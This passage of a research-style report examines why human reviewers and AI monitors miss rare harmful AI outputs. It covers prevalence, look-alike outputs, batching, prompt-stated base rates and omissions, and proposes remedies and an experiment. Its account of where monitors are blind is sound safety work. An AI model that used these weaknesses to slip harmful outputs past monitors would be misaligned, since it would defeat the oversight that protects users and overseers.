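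Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains the difference. They showed 51 people 600 dots with feedback after each answer and 600 without. In each part, the share of dots from the blue half fell from 50% to 10% after the first 200. As blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Their d′ stayed about the same.

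Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they seldom answer "blue" and compensate by answering it more often. People who get feedback learn that a growing share of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become stricter. This strictness can persist after feedback stops. In a second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who got feedback first did not broaden the category once it was removed.

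Removing feedback doesn't always reverse the effect. Caruso and colleagues review recent studies in which people searched for road hazards or cancerous blood cells. Without feedback, people did not become reliably stricter, but they did not broaden their definition of a target either. Fleck and Mitroff also gave no feedback, but they told people how often to expect a target, and misses still rose when targets were rare. Knowing that targets are rare may therefore be enough to make people stricter.

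People who review alerts could come to flag too much or too little over time. They judge one output at a time, often on a continuum from harmless to harmful, and seldom learn whether a dismissal was correct. These conditions resemble the ones in which people broaden their definition of what they are looking for. The research proposal task is the closest match to alert review because it also required people to judge meaning. On the other hand, a reviewer who has seen 100 false alarms in a row knows that real harm is rare and may start to dismiss alerts too readily.

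Both kinds of drift distort a team's measurements. If reviewers broaden their definition of harmful, the monitor's precision will seem to improve even though its flags haven't changed, and if they narrow it, precision will seem to fall. To detect drift, a team could mix the same 50 borderline outputs into the queue every few months and check whether the share that reviewers call harmful has changed.

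### Look-alikes and long records

In 1989, the psychologists John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys proposed that a target is harder to find when it resembles the distractors, the items that are not targets. They also proposed that it is harder to find when the distractors differ from one another, because no single item then stands out. Alert queues are difficult in both respects. In the running example, about four fifths of the false alarms are look-alikes, and they may come from subjects as different as chemistry homework and crime fiction.

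Look-alikes also take longer to dismiss. In *Determinants of Dwell Time in Visual Search* (2011), Stefanie Becker tracked the eyes of 12 students as they looked for a complete ring among rings with small gaps. They looked most often, and generally longest, at rings whose lines were as thick as the target's. A team that estimates review time from ordinary outputs may therefore underestimate how long its alerts will take to check.

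People may also give up before they find the target when there are more distractors, according to *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*. For someone reviewing alerts, the equivalent would be a longer agent record. People also don't reliably search longer when the target is harder to find. In *Excessive Searching in Visual Search*, Hunt, Nowakowska and colleagues (2023) made a tilted line harder or easier to find by varying the angles of the lines around it. They measured how much people's accuracy suffered when they had only a fifth of a second to look, and this did not predict how much longer people searched when they had unlimited time.

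#### Similarity and rarity together

Few experiments have varied similarity and prevalence together, and those available don't directly test whether rarity harms detection more when items look alike. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, had people alternate between two searches. Target prevalence was 10%, 50% or 90% in the first search and always 50% in the second. The first search biased people's answers in the second only when the items in both looked alike. A reviewer who moves from a queue with few real alerts to one with many might likewise remain too reluctant to flag outputs if those in the two queues are similar.

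In *The Target Prevalence Effect is Mitigated by Less Resource Demanding Stimuli*, people looked for a rotated scene in a rapid series of upright ones. Making rotated scenes rare increased misses less for nature scenes than for city scenes, which take more attention to process. This suggests that rarity increases misses more when the material is harder to process, but the experiment did not vary how closely the target resembled the other items.

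Signal detection theory predicts that rarity will lower the hit rate more when harmful items resemble harmless ones. Suppose rarity leads a reviewer to raise their criterion from a neutral 0 to 0.8, the same shift as in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment. If d′ is 4, the hit rate falls from 98% to 88%. If look-alikes reduce d′ to 2, it falls much further, from 84% to 58%.

### Fatigue in long watches

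People monitoring a display tend to detect fewer signals as the watch goes on, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. This differs from the low-prevalence effect, but rarity matters in long watches too. In the 1960s, Colquhoun and Baddeley had people watch a series of displays for a circle slightly larger than the others. People missed a larger share of these circles when they were rarer.

Breaks may reduce fatigue, but they don't make harmful outputs more common. Fleck and Mitroff offered a break after every 200 trials, and people without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets. Doing the rare-target trials at the beginning or the end of the 80-minute session made no systematic difference, which is further evidence that tiredness did not cause the increase in misses.

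Watching a live stream may also produce somewhat different errors from working through a queue. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that how often targets appeared had no effect on false alarms. The paper suggests that people judging separate cases may, when unsure, answer according to how often previous cases contained a target, while people watching a stream don't have to answer until a target appears. Alert reviewers have to decide every case, so they could rely on their knowledge that nearly all previous alerts were false.

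### Remedies

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews many failed attempts to help people find rare targets. Showing people live which parts of a display they had not yet looked at neither made them search more thoroughly nor reduced the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Splitting a display into two halves did not help, and forcing people to wait before answering did not eliminate the effect.

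One reported method eliminated people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Researchers asked people to pick the item that most resembled a target, rather than to say whether a target was present. But this produces a false alarm whenever there is no target. The effect returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Asking a reviewer to pick the worst of 20 alerts might help with ranking, but someone would still have to decide whether the worst one was harmful.

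Other methods raise the hit rate by making people more willing to report a target. In one experiment that Peltier and Becker describe, researchers falsely told people they had missed a target after 20% of their correct "no target" answers. Hits rose, but so did false alarms. That may be acceptable when a false alarm only leads to a second review, but a team could make the same trade-off without deceiving its reviewers by telling them to flag anything with more than, say, a 5% chance of being harmful.

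#### Raising the prevalence in the queue

The most direct remedy is to remove false alarms before people see them. Suppose a second monitor in the running example removed 90% of the 10,000 false alarms and wrongly dropped 5% of the 90 harmful outputs. Reviewers would then see about 1,085 alerts, about a ninth as many as before, and about 8% of them would be harmful. Volunteers in the first tool experiment missed 30% of targets at 1% prevalence and 16% at 10% prevalence. If reviewers missed harmful outputs at those rates in the original and new queues, respectively, they would find 72 with the second monitor instead of 63 without it.

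The exact gain depends on whether those miss rates hold for text. But the calculation shows that a second monitor can help people find more harmful outputs, even though it discards a few of them.

#### Probe trials

A team can also add known harmful examples to the review queue. Psychologists call these probe trials. They serve the same purpose as seeded items but test people instead of the monitor. In their first experiment, Becker and colleagues mixed 50 probes into 250 ordinary trials in which 10% of displays contained a target letter. The researchers circled the target after each probe. With the probes added, people found more of the targets in ordinary trials, while false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

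The next experiment tested whether the benefit spreads to other targets. People looked for both a T and an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 probes contained each letter. The last column gives the increase in hit rate divided by its standard deviation across people:

| Share of probes containing the letter | Size of benefit |
|---|---|
| 0% | None detectable (−0.16) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
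| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

In a later experiment, probes raised the average hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in probes, but did not inspect more items before giving up. The share of targets they missed without ever looking at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%.

This explains why the benefit did not spread to a letter that never appeared in a probe. By analogy, a reviewer who often sees seeded weapons recipes might get better at noticing recipes but not an agent that copies customer data. The letters in these experiments shared almost no features, so the benefit might spread further between related kinds of harm. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples from a broad category, such as weapons, might improve detection of the whole category, but they did not test this.

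In a fourth experiment, people found more of the frequently probed targets even without feedback, when the probes looked like ordinary trials. With feedback, they also found more of the targets that appeared in only 20% of the probes. Becker and colleagues recommend immediate feedback, especially after a missed probe, because a target that people don't notice can't change how common they think targets are. Telling reviewers they were right after every correct dismissal, however, would mostly remind them that harm is rare.

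Probes take up review time. In the experiments with two letters, a quarter of the trials were probes. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each alert opens 240 in an eight-hour shift, so at that rate 60 would be probes and 180 would be real alerts. If the hit rate rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, the reviewer would catch 11% more of the harmful outputs among the real alerts they read, but would read 25% fewer real alerts. If alerts came in random order, the reviewer would therefore find about 17% fewer harmful outputs. Adding probes at that rate makes sense only if reviewers have spare time or if the alerts they skip are very unlikely to be harmful.

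A smaller proportion of probes would take less of reviewers' time, but the benefit may also be smaller. One letter appeared in 20% of the probes, so probes with that letter made up 5% of all trials, and the benefit for that letter was only just statistically significant. Probes might help more in a real queue, where harmful outputs are rarer than the targets in these experiments, but these data don't show whether they would.

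Easy probes could teach reviewers to stop looking too soon. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, researchers secretly controlled when a target appeared in a display. When people could find targets sooner, they also gave up sooner on displays without one, in one condition by more than three seconds, or 25%. If every probe is a blunt request answered in the first line, reviewers may learn to stop reading there. Some probes should therefore be worded indirectly, and some should contain the harm late in a long record.

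Airports already use a similar method called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they have spotted one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose in airports that adopted the system compared with those that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging, so greater alertness may explain part of the improvement. The system's performance data are classified, so it is hard to know which settings work best.

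#### Second readers

As with two-stage monitors, a second reader helps more when the two readers miss different outputs. If each misses 30% of harmful outputs and their errors are independent, both will miss only 9%. Becker and colleagues report that studies have found mixed results on whether double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect.

Studies in which people saw the same display twice suggest that some misses are random and others depend on the target. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, cite an experiment in which missing a target once tended not to change the chance of missing it again. But in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, which used displays with two types of target, people missed the same target twice in 12.8% of cases, compared with 6.8% expected by chance. Some targets are evidently harder to notice, however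 often people look. A second reviewer will probably help least with the harmful outputs that most resemble harmless ones.

#### Choosing and testing reviewers

People differ greatly in how well they find rare targets. Peltier and Becker cite a study of 40 people in which three found none of the rare targets and eight found all of them. In their own study of 141 students, the best predictor of performance at 10% prevalence was performance at 50%, with a correlation of 0.67. Scores on tests of visual working memory, sustained attention and control of attention correlated more weakly with performance at 10% prevalence, at 0.28 to 0.29.

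A team could therefore compare reviewers with a short test where half the outputs are harmful, instead of waiting for enough rare cases. The test would show who is likely to do better, but it would overestimate how much harm they will catch at work. In Peltier and Becker's study, the average hit rate minus the false-positive rate was 56 percentage points at 50% prevalence and 40 at 10%.

To estimate how often reviewers miss harmful outputs, the team has to slip known cases into the ordinary queue. Researchers did this with 100 cases in a mammography clinic, according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. The team should add the cases slowly, because adding 100 in one day of the running example would more than double the number of harmful outputs in the queue, and reviewers might find more of them just because they were less rare.

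## Which findings about human search apply to classifiers

A team that knows how people miss rare targets might expect its monitor to fail in the same ways. Whether it does depends largely on whether the monitor scores each output separately or reads many together:

| Finding about people | Monitor that scores each output separately | Language model that reads many outputs together |
|---|---|---|
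| They miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare | Does not apply while the threshold stays fixed | May apply, but the direction is uncertain |
| They find targets harder to spot among similar items | Applies, though different items may seem similar | Applies, though different items may seem similar |
| They do worse with more items to search | Does not apply | Applies, but much less to recent leading models |
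| They get worse during a long watch | Does not apply | Little sign of it so far |
| They stop searching too soon | Does not apply to a single score | May apply if the model decides how much to check |

### Rarity

A fixed classifier scores each output on its own and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Its hit rate is the probability that a harmful output scores above that threshold. This probability doesn't depend on how common harmful outputs are, so making them rarer lowers only the classifier's precision.

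The single-sentence results from Ghorbanpour and Fraser illustrate this. In the original dataset, 11% of sentences were toxic. The researchers then removed harmless sentences until half were toxic. Llama 3 caught about 98% of toxic sentences and wrongly flagged about 30% of harmless ones in both versions, but its precision rose from 28% in the original to 76% in the balanced version.

The rule holds only if the harmful outputs are of the same kind at both prevalences. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor tested whether a small neural network would broaden a category that became rare, as people did with blue dots. The network learned to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into low and high. On a balanced test, it had an F1 of 0.94 for both categories. When 90% of the numbers came from the lower half, it caught only 61% of those labelled high. They concluded that the network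 had shifted towards the common category, the opposite of what people did.

A simpler explanation is that the researchers assigned the labels partly at random, so a number just below 0.5 had almost an even chance of being labelled "high". Of 1,000 numbers from the skewed set, about 93 from the upper half and 62 from the lower half would get that label. A network with a fixed cut-off at 0.5 would catch 93 of these 155, or 60%, which is almost exactly the reported figure. The network may therefore not have moved its cut-off at all. A monitor's hit rate could also fall without any change in its cut-off if blunt requests disappeared from its traffic and indirect ones remained.

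#### Skewed training data

Rarity can also affect a classifier during training. Suppose a classifier learns to estimate the probability of harm from a training set and flags anything above 50%. With equal-width bell curves, its threshold follows from the earlier formula that weighs misses against false alarms, with both weighted equally and p set to the harmful share of the training set. At a d′ of 3, training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives a threshold of 1.5 and a hit rate of 93%. Training on 1% harmful examples gives a threshold of 3.03 and a hit rate of 49%, although the classifier separates the two groups equally well in both cases. People also raise their threshold when targets are rare, but the classifier's threshold doesn't change with live traffic, and the team can lower it to undo the effect.

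Classifiers can inherit human errors through their training labels. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) warns that labellers who seldom see a category tend to miss it, and that their errors can correlate because they all see the same low prevalence. If three labellers each miss 30% of harmful examples independently, a majority vote misses 22%, but if they all miss the same examples, it misses 30%. A classifier trained on those labels learns to treat the missed kinds of harm as harmless, and lowering its threshold won't fully correct that.

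#### Thresholds that a team adjusts

A team can produce a low-prevalence effect in a classifier by adjusting its threshold as prevalence changes. Suppose a monitor has a d′ of 4 and the team wants half of its alerts to be real. At a prevalence of 1%, the monitor can catch 95% of harmful outputs. At 0.01%, the team has to raise the threshold so far that the monitor catches only 55%. The team makes this trade-off between missed outputs and false alerts deliberately, whereas human searchers often become stricter without deciding to.

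#### What the prompt says about prevalence

Telling a language model how common a target is can shift its criterion for reporting one. In *Represented but misread*, six open models were told that 20% or 80% of a set of German texts were AI-written, then judged whether each text came from a person or an AI. The higher figure moved the criterion towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures. The criterion shifted by an average of 1.19, while d′ changed by an average of 0.14, in no consistent direction. People also shift their criterion, with little change in d′, when targets become rare.

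But the models often adjusted by the wrong amount. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, so an ideal observer would add ln 16, or 2.77, to the log-odds of "AI". Before post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, the models added between 0.18 and 1.40. Afterwards, five of the six added between 3.67 and 10.93. An assistant model told in its prompt that one output in 100,000 is harmful might therefore become far too reluctant to flag anything. It is safer to leave prevalence out of the prompt and set the threshold on the model's scores.

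#### Other outputs in the same call

Even when a model isn't told how common harmful outputs are, its verdict on one output can depend on the others it reads. In *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters judged 2,000 social media comments for harm, both alone and in random batches of 25. Putting the comments into different batches changed 13% to 16% of the verdicts, while trivial changes, such as renaming the item labels, changed at most 7%. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 8% to 15% of their verdicts between batches.

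Gemma 4's AUROC barely changed, from 0.827 for comments read alone to 0.835 in batches, but the share of comments it flagged fell from 49% to 31%. Another model, GLM-4, flagged 48% both ways, although batching changed some of its individual verdicts too.

Xie and Alanwar also edited what a model had read or written before it reached an item, and found that both the other texts in the batch and the model's own earlier verdicts affected its next verdict. More than half of the changes in verdict between batches remained when the model read each batch in nine different orders and the majority verdict was used, partly because reordering a batch doesn't change which texts are in it.

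These batches were random samples from one collection, so they don't show what happens when harm becomes rarer. If a model tends to repeat its past verdicts, a long run of harmless outputs will make it miss more harm, just as people miss more targets when targets are rare. If it tends to alternate its verdicts, the same run will make it more likely to flag outputs as harmful.

The evidence that a model's previous verdict affects its next one is weak. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the same 30 research proposals in 200 different orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance, which suggests that it tends to alternate. But up to 3.4 of those 6.4 percentage points could arise even if it always gave each proposal the same verdict, because after one acceptable proposal has appeared,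 fewer acceptable ones remain among the other 29.

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) gave 12 models a conversation in which most earlier answers were "yes" or most were "no", then asked for a new judgement. The usual verdict differed from the verdict without history in 15.3% of cases, and in about 11% for content moderation. Items on which a model was already uncertain shifted most. Temkit reports an overall shift towards "no", but by the paper's own formula the figures correspond to a shift towards "yes". A follow-up on two models' token probabilities also found "yes" more likely after either kind of history. A team can't tell from this study whether a run of harmless verdicts would make its monitor stricter or looser, but scoring each output in a fresh call avoids the problem.

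### Similarity

Overlap between harmful and harmless outputs limits how well any observer can tell them apart, because the total-variation bound applies to people as well as classifiers. But people and classifiers can extract different information from the same text, so outputs that look alike to one may be easy for the other to separate.

*Represented but misread* gives a striking example. Its smallest texts were 300 chat messages, cut to 25 words each, that students or AI models had written. The d′ for people below comes from their AUROC of 0.82:

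| Judge | d′ |
|---|---|
| Classifier that counts words | 1.73 |
| Probes on models' activations (median) | 1.35 |
| People | 1.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B's own answers | −0.81 |

The negative value means Gemma rated the human messages as more AI-like than the AI ones. Most of the assistant models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI writing, although in these messages they were signs of human writing. The information was available to the models, since simple probes could find it, but the models' answers used the wrong cues.

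People therefore can't reliably predict which outputs a monitor will confuse. Two outputs that seem identical to a person may differ in a cue left by the program that generated them. A monitor may also give a high score to an output that seems obviously harmless, as when an early version of HaloGuard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". A team collecting look-alikes for testing should include harmless outputs that the monitor scores highly as well as those that people find hard to tell from harmful ones.

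Models may also be worse than people at detecting harm caused by omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that model judges were especially likely to miss omissions in AI-written clinical notes. It cites a study of a different task, in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions in AI-drafted messages to patients, and about the same share of the factual errors. Five kinds of remedy, including new prompts and repeated votes, changed the model judges' threshold, but the judges still could not distinguish complete notes from incomplete ones well enough to be useful. A team that monitors for missing safety warnings should test those cases separately.

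### Number of items

Psychologists vary the number of items in a display to find out whether people can take them all in at once. A green circle among red circles stands out however many red ones there are, an effect called pop-out. Finding a green L among red Ls and green Ts takes longer with each added item, because the searcher has to check both colour and shape. This is called conjunction search.

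Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, found a similar contrast in four models that could read images, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models found pop-out targets with perfect accuracy among 4 to 50 distractors. In conjunction search, they were right about 90% of the time with five objects, and accuracy fell substantially as the number of objects grew. Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, also found that advanced models showed pop-out for colour and size but were limited in conjunction search.

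Campbell and colleagues attribute the errors to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A model that represents "green", "red", "L" and "T" separately can combine the green of one letter with the shape of another. When models described scenes with 8 to 15 objects, they made more errors if more objects shared a colour with one neighbour and a shape with another, which creates more chances for such mix-ups. GPT-4V identified all the objects' features in 85% of visual puzzles shown as one image and in 100% of those split into separate images.

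#### A comparison with 1,250 people

The models in that study are now outdated, and the researchers did not test people on the same images. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Like Attention?*, showed the same images to 1,250 people and three lightweight Google models, and asked whether each image contained a plain yellow square, or a yellow cube in the three-dimensional versions. Each image held 4 to 256 objects, and half of the images contained the target. There were nine conditions, ranging from targets with a unique colour to targets identifiable only by their combination of colour, shape and texture.

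The conditions that were hard for people were usually hard for the models. Across the 18 combinations of condition and dimension, the rank correlation between human and model error rates was 0.82. Human response times predicted the models' errors better, with a correlation of 0.91.

People and the models made quite different kinds of error. When there was no target, people took longer in nearly all conditions and were right more often. The models instead gave the same answer to many images. At 256 objects, they missed at most 9% of yellow squares among yellow circles and blue squares, but reported a yellow square in over half of the images that had none. When the distractors were textured yellow squares, the models almost never raised a false alarm but missed about half of the targets.

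The error rate alone doesn't show this difference. Suppose half the trials contain a target. An observer who misses 9% of targets and raises false alarms on 50% of the other trials is wrong 30% of the time, with a d′ of 1.3 and a criterion of −0.7. An observer with 50% misses and 1% false alarms is wrong 26% of the time, with a d′ of 2.3 and a criterion of 1.2. The second observer distinguishes targets from other items much better but is far too reluctant to report targets.

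In one case, adding blue circles to a display of yellow circles and blue squares made the search easier for people but caused the models to make more errors. People could ignore everything blue, and at 128 items the change reduced the number of yellow circles from 64 to 42. The models apparently made more errors because they did not narrow the search in this way.

#### Newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which can spend extra computation on a hard image. Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, compared older and newer models on a search for a red T among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 items, accuracy was:

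| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% |
| o4-mini | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini rarely raised false alarms, so an accuracy near 50% means they missed nearly every target. They may have been unable to see the difference, or they may have required too much evidence before saying "yes", and accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations. The newer models' 98% accuracy means one error in 50 images. They have largely overcome this limit, but the result doesn't show that they would reach the error rates needed to detect rare harm.

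Wick used the number of reasoning tokens a model used as a rough equivalent of response time. In a large set of human data, each added item slowed people by 25.7 milliseconds when there was no target and 9.2 when there was one, because they had to search more of the display before ruling a target out. GPT-5.5 showed the reverse, using 2.9 extra tokens per item without a target and 5.0 with one. But when all the letters were black, GPT-5.5, like people, needed more per item without a target (12.5 extra tokens) than with one (3.8). The difference between people and models therefore depends on the task.

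Other results also differed from the usual human pattern. People who have found one target tend to miss further ones, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 counted up to four targets correctly in 99.3% and 96.7% of images, respectively. People quickly notice a tilted bar among vertical ones, so they can easily tell when it is absent, but Opus was right on only 51 of 100 images without a tilted bar. The wording may have contributed, because the question named a "tilted" bar in one version and a "vertical" bar in the other.

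Campbell and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Wick all included a target in half of their images, so none of the three studies can show whether models miss more targets when targets are rare. For monitoring, these studies and tests with long texts suggest that reading many items at once is riskier with a small, cheap model than with a leading one.

### Fatigue and stopping early

A classifier that checks each output in a separate model call does not tire as human searchers do. Each call starts with the same weights and instructions, and nothing carries over from earlier outputs. If a monitor's hit rate falls during the day, the team should look for a change in the traffic, the software or the model version.

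A long call carries information from one item to the next, so a gradual decline is possible. Temkit found little sign of one, because five earlier answers had about the same effect as fifty. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B, whose token probabilities kept moving between five and fifty turns. An item's position also matters. Xie and Alanwar found that reordering the other items changed 4% of verdicts on the first item and about 10% to 12% on later ones. This looks like an effect of context, which a rest would not fix, since the model gives its first verdict before it has written any others.

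A searcher can quit early only if it decides when to stop. A classifier that calculates one score from a whole text doesn't make that decision, although it may give some parts too little weight. Reasoning models and agents do. On Wick's search for a black T among black Ls, Claude Opus 4.8 could choose how much to reason, and it used only three or four tokens per image. It was right every time, but it also reasoned very little on the bars, where it was often wrong. A reviewer that opens files or runs searches could similarly stop before it reaches the harmful step.

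*Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a way to measure how much a reviewer model checks at different error rates. The model checks short financial reports that contain either no error or one planted wrong figure. It can look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups cover everything. The experimenters set the error rate, tell the model what it is, and count the lookups. A team could run the same test on an agent that investigates alerts by counting how many steps of each record it opens.

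### Whether shared difficulty means shared mechanisms

Campbell and colleagues take the similarity between people and models as evidence that common principles govern both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the same principles of similarity and variety that guide human attention, though they conclude that the underlying computations differ. A correlation of 0.82 across conditions gives this view some support, as does the finding that mix-ups between shared features predict errors.

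The alternative is that some tasks are harder for any observer. Imagine one without human limits on attention, which examines every item in a display but gets a slightly noisy reading of each. It reports a target if the highest reading passes a threshold. If d′ is 4 for each item and the observer always uses the best threshold, its error rate is 4.3% with 4 items and 16.5% with 256, because noise is more likely to produce a high reading when there are more items. The observer would also make more errors if the distractors were more similar to the target.

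If people and models both find a task hard, that is therefore weak evidence that they share a mechanism. The differences between them are more informative. When the experimenters added blue circles, the task became easier for people and harder for models, which would not happen if the task were hard in itself. Albrecht and Spektor make a related point, that a model can reproduce human behaviour without working in the same way.

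Human results can suggest test cases for a monitor even if people and monitors fail for different reasons. If people struggle with long records full of look-alikes, a team can sensibly test its monitor on such records. Borrowing a remedy is riskier. Probe trials help people partly by changing how common they think targets are, and a monitor that scores each output separately has no such expectation to change. The nearest equivalent is to put labelled examples in the prompt. In *Represented but misread*, 16 examples reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages, while two examples hardly helped. The examples probably helped by showing the models which features go with which label, rather than by changing how common the models expected AI texts to be.

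Moving from images to text adds further doubt about whether the findings apply. An image model converts a picture into patches and can lose fine detail or confuse neighbouring objects. A text monitor receives the exact words in order, and a team can easily separate one output from the next. Campbell and colleagues note that language models solved text versions of analogy problems that image models often failed in visual form.

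The contrast between pop-out and conjunction search may still have a textual version. A slur might stand out in any list, while a synthesis route among chemistry answers might be recognisable only from its combination of topic, detail and purpose. Karne's finding that monitors catch blunt requests more often than indirect ones fits this, but those monitors read one request at a time, so the finding can't show how the number of items affects detection.

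### An experiment that would test transfer

A direct test would give people and models the same texts and vary rarity, similarity and the number of items separately. Researchers could start with 400 harmful outputs, half blunt and half indirect, and use all of them in every condition. They would also need about 40,000 ordinary harmless outputs and 40,000 look-alikes. The conditions for the models would be every combination of:

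- a prevalence of 50%, 10% or 1%
- ordinary harmless outputs or look-alikes
- 1, 10 or 100 items per call

The prompt would not mention prevalence, and the researchers would randomize the order of the outputs. At 50% prevalence, they would repeat the test with ten fresh sets of 400 harmless outputs, because one set would give too rough an estimate of the false-positive rate. They would also rename the item labels and reword the instructions, as Xie and Alanwar did, to measure how many verdicts change for trivial reasons.

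An experiment with four groups of 200 people would show whether the low-prevalence effect appears in text at all, which none of the experiments on images can establish. Participants would read outputs one at a time, without feedback. Harmful outputs would make up either 50% or 1% of the total, and the harmless ones would be either ordinary outputs or look-alikes. If each person judged 200 short outputs, each group at 1% would see 400 harmful ones in total.

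Each model would give every output a score and a yes-or-no verdict. The researchers would calculate d′ from the AUROC of the scores, and the criterion from the verdicts. Both scores and verdicts are necessary because verdicts alone can be uninformative. In 23 of 36 tests in *Represented but misread*, a model gave more than 95% of the texts the same answer even though its underlying preferences varied. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) uses the same two measures to study when language models decide to act. As Cacioli points out, two models with the same AUROC can have very different criteria and need different corrections. The researchers should also compare hit rates at the same false-positive rate, in case the scores do not form bell curves of equal width.

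The hypotheses predict different results for the models:

| Hypothesis | When harm becomes rarer | When look-alikes replace ordinary outputs | When items per call increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model judges each output independently | No change in d′ or c | d′ falls | No change in d′ or c |
| The model becomes cautious, as people do | c rises in large batches; d′ stays the same | d′ falls | The effect of rarity on c grows |
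| The model judges outputs by contrast with their neighbours | c falls in large batches; d′ stays the same | d′ falls, and c may shift | The effect of rarity on c grows |
| Outputs compete for the model's attention | Little change in c | d′ falls | d′ falls, especially among look-alikes |

Every hypothesis predicts that rarity will not affect a model that reads one item per call but will make people stricter. More than one hypothesis could be true of a model that reads batches. For example, as batches grow, it might become more cautious and also get worse at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones.

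Hit rates alone could not distinguish these explanations, because caution and competition both lower them. They could also suggest a false interaction, because the same rise in the criterion lowers the hit rate more among look-alikes, where d′ is smaller, even if similarity does not increase caution. With 400 harmful outputs and a hit rate of 80%, the margin of error at 1% prevalence would be about 0.14 for d′ and 0.07 for the criterion. These margins are small enough to detect a shift much smaller than the 0.8 that Fleck and Mitroff found in people.

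A team could correct a shift in the criterion by setting a separate threshold for each batch size, but it would need smaller batches or a better model if d′ fell.

A prevalence of 1% is still far above one in 100,000, but the researchers could test models at lower prevalences with little extra work. A model that keeps no memory between calls uses only the current call's input, so its judgement of a batch with one harmful output among 99 harmless ones doesn't depend on how often such batches appear. The researchers could measure the hit rate on these batches and the false-positive rate on batches with no harmful outputs. People remember how long it has been since they last saw a target, so testing them at the same rarity would take millions of judgements.
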